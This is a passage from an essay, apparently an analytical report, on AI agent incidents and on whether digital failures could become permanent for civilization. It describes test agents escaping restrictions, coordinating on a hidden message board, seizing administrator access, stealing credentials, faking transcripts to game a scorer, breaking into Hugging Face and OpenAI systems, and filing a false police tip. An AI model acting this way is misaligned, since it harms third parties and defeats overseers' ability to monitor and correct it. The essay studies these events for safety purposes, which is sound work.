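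This was only partly an emergent failure, because individual agents had been trying to get around their restrictions since May. But the investigators think the group did things that even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have done alone. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in.

### How long it took to notice and stop them

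OpenAI describes several missed chances in its August technical report on the incident. Agents posted their first message on 12 May. On 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders worked out that agents were using the package store to communicate. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later, the agents' traffic crashed the store. Responders then found that agents had given themselves administrator control. The responders took the store offline and replaced it with a rebuilt one on 6 July.

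Agents had set up a new message board by 8 July. OpenAI had trained these agents while the first board was in use, and later found that the training had rewarded this kind of improvised communication. Rebuilding the store removed the old messages but could not remove a tendency stored in the model's weights.

The agents were in Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days, over a weekend. Hugging Face's security tools produced warnings, but nobody connected them in time, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had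 already replaced two of them. From this, the companies learned that they were probably investigating the same attack.

| Episode | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First message board | An OpenAI team sees it, 26 May | OpenAI takes the store offline, 5 July | 40 days |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Agents get in, 11 July | Hugging Face cuts them off, 13 July | About 2½ days |
| Takeover of OpenAI's own systems | Alert, 19 July | OpenAI starts stopping the tests, the same day | 5½ hours |
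| Escape during a training run | Detection, 20 September | Human reviewers step in | About 2 hours |

The last row comes from a lawsuit that California filed in November, and no court has tested the claim. If it is accurate, OpenAI noticed within minutes this time but still took two hours to act.

Most of the agents stopped without intervention from anyone who knew about the attack. Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the runs ended at the same moment, for reasons Wijk and colleagues don't know. These included the runs of every central coordinator they identified. The attack had also revealed little about the scorer, which gave the remaining agents less reason to continue. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day, before OpenAI knew about the attack.

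The attack had paused, but the agents had left things behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found signing keys in a readable part of the store and used them to regain administrator control. They then took over part of OpenAI's research computing and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. The tool had raised the alarm more than two hours earlier, and OpenAI reports no attempt to switch it off.

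### The clean-up

Hugging Face made its repairs fairly quickly. Three days after cutting the agents off, it reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had fixed the flaw they used to get in, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It had also begun replacing other secrets as a precaution.

Replacing extra secrets was wise because the agents had disguised what they stole. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that Hugging Face recovered once it had worked out the disguise. If the company had replaced only that quarter, the rest would still have worked. OpenAI's experience on 19 July shows what can happen when stolen keys are not replaced.

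The evidence of the attack survived. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's explanation that it recovered about 17,600 actions from the logs of a sandbox the agents had used and matched them with its own records. Hugging Face analysed them with AI and estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because their safety filters couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from planning one, so it ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own hardware. A company that relied entirely on hosted models would have had to do the work much more slowly.

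OpenAI had more to repair. On 20 July, it removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. It also disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and by then it had begun to rebuild the whole compromised cluster. By 23 July, staff reported that everything running on that family of models was off, but on 29 July they found another version still in use. OpenAI also stopped training the model and moved its weights into restricted storage. It gave no end date for the rebuild in its August report, and it was allowing models back into use only case by case.

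Hugging Face found no changes to public models or datasets, and its published software matched the expected versions. The agents had read one internal database but not written to it. They also had write access to the company's source code. OpenAI reports that they changed one private repository and proposed an update, which never reached the published software. According to noze, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes to the source code. The update's branch no longer existed afterwards, which may explain why the two accounts don't quite match.

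The agents also copied four of Hugging Face's private code repositories and five datasets that held solutions to security tests. They put some of the private data on public sites, so the harm, like that from the leaked database described earlier, is permanent, though small. The most lasting effect may be on the tests, because scores will mean less if the solutions end up in a model's training data.

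Outsiders have checked the attack more closely than the repairs. Wijk and colleagues' investigation did not cover OpenAI's own clean-up, and Hugging Face gave its account as the victim of the attack. However, OpenAI hired advisers, including CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

The records may not be fully reliable either. Agents put a lot of effort into faking their own transcripts, and Wijk and colleagues found at least some faked entries in roughly 7% of those they examined. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both accounts could be right if the monitors use a different record. The fakes were small tests aimed at the scorer, but a repair team would want to check an agent's transcript against a second source.

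### Did it help that one company ran all the agents?

The agents were much easier to stop because one company ran them all. Once OpenAI understood the problem, it could end the tests, delete the message boards and lock away the model without asking anyone. If 70 companies had each run 10 of the 700 attacking agents, each would have had to make the same decision. If each had a 90% chance of acting on the first day, an average of seven companies would have left 70 agents running, and the chance of all 70 companies acting would have been less than one in a thousand. A few remaining agents could matter, since agents in a single test run compromised OpenAI's systems on 19 July.

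Single ownership mattered less for Hugging Face, which protected itself by cutting off access. That didn't require knowing who owned the agents, so it would have worked just as well against agents from 70 companies.

Having a single owner also made the failure more likely. The agents shared a package store, ran on closely related models and got stuck on the same impossible tasks, so a trick that helped one usually helped the others. Agents from 70 companies would have had less in common, though they could still have interacted on public websites.

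OpenAI had complete authority over its agents, but for most of those weeks it did not understand the problem well enough to use it. Different people saw different parts of the problem, and in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand what the message board meant. OpenAI's authority also did not extend beyond its own systems. It needed Hugging Face to compare evidence, the maker of Artifactory to fix the software, and another company to remove files that the agents had stored on its service.

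### Other incidents

Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. One of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The operator of a package library can delete a malicious package, but the owners of systems that have already run it usually have to clean those systems themselves.

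Later that year, Anthropic's agents sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police and submitted a federal form after being told not to. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) reports both incidents from the company's disclosure of 9 October. The police can discard a false tip once they know it is false, but they can't recover the time they spent on it. Questioning or arresting someone because of the tip would have been harder to put right.

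Three events in October resembled the July incident on a small scale. Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI models, told agents never to give up and asked them for the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist. According to GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* (2026), about 40 agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark, and agents again set up a shared message board. Epoch AI's staff noticed the traffic and opened a hotline where the agents could write to them. In three hours, the agents sent it 487 messages, some posing as staff, and sent more than 36,000 requests to a decoy.

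*AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that no private data leaked. Trajectory Labs suspended all its tests on 2 November, 13 days after the first event. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon with the built-in safeguards on, although Epoch AI has not verified which models were involved. By contrast, OpenAI attributes much of its own incident to missing safeguards.

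The public record is probably incomplete. California claims that OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told investigators about more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Not all of these were successful attacks. The complaint also cites incidents involving Australian government websites and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. ABC Color's *California demanda a OpenAI por falta de seguridad de sus modelos* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the news agency AFP it had strengthened its safeguards and its detection of unexpected behavior, and that Hugging Face chose not to sue.

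Companies are also slow to report incidents. The security firm Manifold Security has listed 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents did harm that their operators did not intend. The median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days, and fewer than a quarter of the disclosures fully explained the cause, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026). Other companies can't look for leftover keys or copied files from an incident they don't know about.

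OpenAI seems to be catching some problems earlier. On 18 November, it disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to someone unauthorised. The agent never ran them, so there was nothing to undo.

Experiments with agents in ordinary settings have produced smaller failures of the same kind. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts, chat and control of a computer, and had twenty researchers interact with them for two weeks. One agent had promised to keep a secret but had no tool for deleting a single email, so it destroyed its own mail setup. The owner lost a working system, and the secret was no safer because the email was still on the provider's server. In another case, two agents kept replying to each other for at least nine days, though anyone could have quickly ended the conversation.

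### How much people already depend on agents

The number of agents could soon be very large. Epoch AI's upper estimate is nearly 2 billion, assuming the agents run on cheap models, and near-daily use of AI has more than doubled (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Google's chief executive said in April 2025 that well over 30% of the company's new code involved suggestions from AI, and the share has very probably risen since.

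These figures measure use rather than dependence. A programmer who accepts AI suggestions every day may be able to work without them, only more slowly. Drills with the agents switched off would measure dependence directly, but few companies seem to run them, and no public survey collects the results. Preparation may lag behind use. In an IBM study that Cross cites, only 37% of executives said their rules for governing AI were designed to keep up as they deployed more agents.

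Agents also depend on a few suppliers. Synergy Research Group estimates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had a little over 60% of the cloud market in 2025. A handful of developers make the most capable models. A failure at one supplier can stop many companies' agents at once, as when Microsoft's November outage cut agents off from their users' email. But this concentration would make the emergency halt discussed earlier easier to organise than if most agents ran on open models and private computers.

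### The four conditions

| Condition | What would meet it | Nearest evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroyed corrective capacity | Nobody can detect the agents, stop them or restore what they changed | On 19 July, agents controlled part of OpenAI's research computing and held credentials for its monitoring tool | Not met, but closest of the four |
| Physical damage | Agents wreck equipment that takes years to replace | None in these incidents, which all involved software and data | Not met |
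| Entrenched new equilibrium | A failed arrangement persists because leaving it is costly | Agents re-created their message board within three days of the rebuild | Not met, since OpenAI could lock the model away |
| Lost shared infrastructure | Many parties lose a system that none of them can rebuild | Agents gained administrator access at Hugging Face, which many developers rely on | Not met, since the public service was intact |

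The evidence is strongest for physical damage and weakest for entrenchment. People would notice a wrecked power station immediately, but a gradual loss of skills or alternatives would not appear in an incident report. So the absence of entrenchment from the list of incidents is only weak evidence that it isn't happening.

People regained control every time, which is the case for optimism. Hugging Face kept serving its users, and OpenAI reports no effect on its customers. The recoveries required only ordinary measures: blocked connections, new credentials, clean copies and people who could compare notes. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In a test OpenAI built after the incident, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and controls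 of its commercial products.

Computer scientist Stuart Russell sees the same events as a warning. He points out that OpenAI lost control of a large part of its own computing, and says something similar could easily happen in financial markets, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. One of the three investigators of the July attack, writing personally on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot" that might be the last. The European Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, but so far it has only asked them for information, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*.

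Both sides have the facts right but disagree about what a run of successful recoveries predicts. Suppose none of the 59 incidents on Manifold's list left a system beyond repair. If the incidents were independent and equally risky, that would be strong evidence against a risk above about 5% per incident. But it would be compatible with a risk of 1%, which would give a 55% chance of no irreversible failure in 59 incidents and a 45% chance of at least one in the next 59. The record is also a weaker guide than this arithmetic suggests because future incidents will involve more capable agents, though better monitoring should reduce the risk.

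The agents' aims also limit what we can learn from these recoveries. In July they were trying to get a score on a test, and staying in control of the systems they entered was useful to them only for that. At 17:11 on 19 July, after taking over the cluster, they deleted some of the programs and storage they had created there. At 17:34 an agent solved its assigned exercise, and three minutes later OpenAI began stopping the tests. Agents whose goal required them to keep running would have had a reason to use the monitoring tool's credentials first.

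## Can a purely digital failure be permanent for a civilization?

Philosophers who study threats to humanity's future use the strictest standard of irreversibility, under which a failure is irreversible only if neither the people alive nor any of their descendants could ever reverse it. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely, or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential for good future development. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) divides existential catastrophes into extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilization, and a dystopia in which civilization continues but stays "locked into a terrible form".

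A war that killed 99% of people would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors' descendants rebuilt. Bostrom expects that people would eventually rebuild even after a complete collapse, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse has to explain why they wouldn't.

Bostrom suggests that civilization might never recover from a collapse if survivors lacked a critical resource or the human gene pool degenerated. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, Ord gives the example of a catastrophe that also ruins the environment. A purely digital failure leaves the soil, the minerals and the climate as they were. Bostrom also suggests that somebody might discover a way for tiny groups to bring down civilization, and that nobody could erase the knowledge. Self-copying agents that attacked every rebuilt network might have that effect. But people could rebuild without connecting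 their computers, and in 1970 about 3.7 billion people lived that way. If progress then stopped for good, Bostrom would call it "plateauing", which he counts as existential. But it would last only until somebody found a defence, and he points out that a plateau becomes less likely the longer it has to last.

### What digital disasters have cost

Past losses support the view that people can recover from any digital failure. Johansmeyer (2024), in *Why Natural Catastrophes Will Always Be Worse than Cyber Catastrophes*, counted 21 cyber disasters since 1998 that hit many victims and cost at least $800 million each, for a total of $310.4 billion. Natural disasters cost about $4.3 trillion between 1998 and 2021, nearly 14 times as much.

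Johansmeyer, who has worked on loss estimates for the insurance industry, attributes the difference to reversibility. Engineers can often undo a cyber attack from a few places, but repair crews have to go to every broken pole. Hurricane Ida destroyed more than 22,000 power poles and 5,261 transformers in 2021 and left 1.1 million people in Louisiana without electricity for over a week. The 2015 cyber attack on Ukraine's grid cut power for only about six hours.

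Johansmeyer (2023) makes a similar comparison between two energy companies in *How Reversibility Differentiates Cyber from Kinetic Warfare*. Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline, was working again within five days of a cyber attack in 2021. The Syvash wind farm in Ukraine was still out of service nine months after a missile hit it. The attack on Colonial didn't break any equipment, so the comparison shows only that intact equipment restarts quickly. Software can also break equipment, as the generator test in Idaho showed.

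The loss figures are rough. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) expanded the list to 24 events with an average cost of $14.8 billion in 2025 prices. Four outbreaks between 2000 and 2004 make up about 60% of the total cost, and their estimates come largely from popular articles and one security firm that critics accused of alarmism. For CrowdStrike's faulty update, Johansmeyer had to choose between estimates of roughly $1 billion to $1.7 billion and one of $5.4 billion. But even if every figure were ten times too low, 27 years of cyber disasters would have cost about $3.6 trillion, less than natural disasters cost in 24 years.

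Insurers have described scenarios worse than any cyberattack on record. In 2023 Lloyd's of London, an insurance market, published one in which an attack on the global financial system costs $3.5 trillion over five years. In an earlier one, an attack blacks out the northeastern United States and costs between $243 billion and more than $1 trillion. Johansmeyer finds the larger scenario implausible because its cost is more than ten times that of all past cyber disasters combined. Even a $3.5 trillion loss would be less than 1% of what the world produces in five years. It would amount to a bad recession, and people have recovered from many of those.

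The argument from past losses has a weakness because every victim recovered with help from people and systems that still worked. Johansmeyer himself acknowledges one such dependence in *Bad decisions have consequences*, where he notes that reversing an attack takes insurance money and that natural disasters are putting pressure on the same funds. Eling, in *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks*, worries about extreme events that set off a chain reaction across the economy. If most of the world's systems failed at once, we could learn little from smaller failures about how long the restart would take.

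### Restart time against survival time

Maersk's staff could still buy food and drink tap water while they rebuilt the company's computers. A failure could become much worse if repairs took longer than people could live without the failed systems.

How long people can wait depends on three quantities. Let S be the reserve, in days of normal use, m the share of normal use that people can't do without, and f the share that a manual fallback can supply. The reserve then lasts

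S/(m − f) days,

or indefinitely if f is at least as large as m. Here are some illustrative numbers for a city:

| Need | Reserve (S) | Minimum (m) | Lasts with no fallback | Lasts with a partial fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 1 day | 10% | 10 days | 20 days, if tankers bring 5% |
| Food | 12 days | 60% | 20 days | 60 days, if deliveries reach 40% |
| Payments | 7 days of spending in cash | 50% | 14 days | 35 days, if shops sell 30% on credit |

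An outage as long as Microsoft's would use little of these reserves. An outage of four weeks, the time Maersk needed to restore all its laptops, would exhaust all three without a fallback, and the water even with one. The 300-day queue for specialists in the earlier example would exhaust everything. The fallback matters more than the size of the reserve. Doubling the city's food stock extends the 60 days to 120, while raising deliveries from 40% to 60% of normal means the stock never runs out.

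The table is too pessimistic about payments, because cash can be spent again, for example when a shop uses it to pay its staff. When a staff dispute closed Ireland's main banks for about six months in 1970, people kept trading with cheques that nobody could clear. Shopkeepers and publicans knew their customers well enough to judge whose cheques were good. Strangers buying from one another through agents would find this harder. The world usually has several months' supply of grain in storage, so the main problem with food would be moving it. People can organise that with trucks, radios and paper lists, provided they still have fuel and know whom to call.

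A long enough failure could therefore kill a great many people, particularly in large cities. To be permanent, it would also have to stop the survivors from ever rebuilding. Many people have their own wells and grow much of their own food, and far more books, tools and machines would survive than after a war. Skilled people would be scarce, but a few experts can train many successors if they have time, as with the shrinking workforce described earlier.

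Research on past societies suggests that recovery is normal, though slow. In *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (2024), Riris and colleagues used archaeological dates from 16 regions to trace populations over 30,000 years, and found that those that had suffered more downturns tended to withstand later ones better and recover faster. William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), thinks civilization would probably recover even from a catastrophe that killed most people, but worries that a society that had burned its easily mined coal would find it harder to industrialize again.

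This evidence may not fully apply to modern societies, because most of the populations Riris and colleagues studied were hunter-gatherers or farmers, who didn't depend on distant power stations. A society that has avoided breakdowns for a long time might also be out of practice at recovering. But neither point is a reason to think rebuilding would fail forever. Restart time is therefore a strong argument that a digital failure could be catastrophic, but a weak argument that it could be permanent.

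### Records with no other copy

A failure could also destroy the only records of who owns what and who owes whom, or corrupt every backup of them.

People have rebuilt destroyed land records before. The Chicago fire of 1871 burned the county's records, but private firms that researched property titles had saved their own notes, and Illinois passed a law letting courts rely on them. Recovery was harder in Cambodia, where the Khmer Rouge abolished private property in the 1970s and destroyed the land records. When the government allowed private ownership again in 1989, it mostly recognised whoever was living on the land as its owner. Many earlier owners never got their property back, and disputes continued for decades, but people could own land again.

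Debts are harder to reconstruct than land because there is nothing physical to inspect. If a bank lost its records, depositors would bring in their old statements, while borrowers would have a reason to stay quiet. The bank would probably know much more about what it owed than about what others owed it. The government might have to cancel old balances and start again. West Germany did something close to this on purpose in 1948, when its currency reform wiped out more than nine tenths of the value of most savings, but the economy grew quickly afterwards.

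Losing bank and property records would irreversibly harm the people whose claims vanished, and perhaps do lasting damage to trust in banks. But a society can still issue new money and titles, and having claims that people accept matters more to it than recovering the old ones.

### Damage that builds up

Both arguments so far involve one large failure. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this the decisive view, after Ord's description of an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". She proposes an alternative, the accumulative view, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly classifies gradual loss of control as unintended, caused by many AI systems, and impossible to trace to one agent or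 moment.

Suppose a society starts with 100 units of resilience. Each year, disruptions such as fraud, manipulation and outages remove 6 units and repairs restore 5. The society would survive a 50-unit shock in year 10, when it has 90 units, but the same shock would destroy it in year 60, when it has 40. The shock alone would therefore not explain the collapse.

The result depends on the society never responding to its decline. This is the main objection in Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which says that Kasirzadeh models only feedback that makes matters worse and leaves out people who notice, object and organise. The example supports him, because even a fairly weak response stops the decline. If people add extra repairs each year equal to a tenth of the resilience they have lost, the decline stops at 90 units, because by then the extra repairs amount to 1 unit a year.

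But people may never make the extra effort to respond if the disruptions drive away those who do the repairs or leave the public unable to agree on what is happening. Kasirzadeh's list of harms includes surveillance and the erosion of trust, both of which could have that effect. Her argument has the same gap as the one about restart time, because low resilience better explains why a society would collapse than why its descendants could never rebuild.

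### Institutions that no longer need people

Restart times, lost records and accumulated damage concern failures in which something stops working. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a world in which companies, governments and the media keep working, and may even work better, but no longer serve people.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that companies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need them. Workers have received about 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials who cooperate. Competition will push companies and governments to replace people with AI, and those that refuse may lose to those that don't. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen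 to its citizens. Each change makes the others harder to resist, because companies that gain economic power can use it to influence laws and public opinion.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have little say over what the economy or the state does. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford land, energy and food in a world that looks rich. Relative disempowerment could easily go unnoticed because growth would be high.

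The loss could be permanent because people would no longer have the means to reverse it. A general strike costs a country's owners and rulers most of their income if workers produce 60% of output, but they can wait for it to end if workers produce only 5%. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even terrible past regimes depended on people, so those regimes tended to fail if they treated people badly enough. An institution run by AI would not face that limit.

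Jedlička's objection that it is implausible for societies to slide into powerlessness without serious conflict applies here too. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who compares technology to a door that people open and then decide whether to walk through. California's lawsuit against OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack is a small example of the resistance Jedlička expects. He doesn't think resistance guarantees a good result, since he also expects fear of advanced AI to cause upheavals.

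Governments that live on oil revenue don't need to tax their citizens much, and political scientists have often found them less democratic, although they disagree about how strong the effect is. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. If the comparison carries over to AI, a country that secures people's rights and a share of AI profits while it still depends on their work could keep those protections after it no longer does. Norway's case is encouraging but not a reliable precedent, because even oil states need far more human cooperation than a fully automated state would.

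This argument seems more serious than the ones about collapse because it explains why people couldn't recover. It is also more speculative, since it assumes that AI replaces people in nearly all work, which today's agents are far from doing, and that the people affected act too late.

### An order that maintains itself

Bostrom uses the term "flawed realization" for a future that has advanced technology but has gone wrong in a way nobody can feasibly fix. He lists harmful competition in "a large ecology of machine intelligences" among the processes that could ruin such a future. It could also go wrong because a single ruler or institution holds on to power.

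Human regimes end partly because rulers die, their successors want different things, and soldiers sometimes refuse orders. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that AI able to do nearly all human mental work could remove these weaknesses. An institution could store its goals digitally, staff itself with AI systems that pursue them, and replace any system that drifted with an earlier copy. If it also had enough power to defeat every rival, they think it could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

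Copying makes it more plausible that a purely digital failure could be permanent. Suppose an institution keeps five copies of its goals, each with an independent 1% chance of corruption a year, and every year the majority version replaces the others. A majority would be corrupted in the same year about once in 100,000 years. With 11 copies, that would happen about once in 2 billion years.

That calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. If a shared fault has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of corrupting all of them, the institution lasts about 1,000 years on average, however many copies it keeps. Power is also harder to protect than information. For an even chance of surviving a million years, the institution would have to keep the yearly risk of overthrow below about seven in ten million. It would also need AI systems that reliably pursue the goals their makers give them,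 which developers can't yet build. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that AI could lead to very stable societies, calls this one of the weakest parts of his case in the Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”*.

Today's agents belong to many competing companies and governments, so they are far from an order of this kind. *What is lock-in?* gives Riedel's definition, which requires a single decision-making agency at the highest level whose values never change. But such an agency could use the tools for repairing failures, such as offline backups and automatic rollback, to undo reforms as easily as a company undoes a bad update.

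A digital failure could also make lock-in more likely. After a severe enough failure, governments might create an authority that could monitor and stop every agent in the world. Bostrom warns in a note that coordination strong enough to watch the whole population would risk permanent repression. Governments could reduce that risk by letting the authority halt agents but not direct them, and by having its powers expire after, say, 30 days unless several legislatures vote to renew them.
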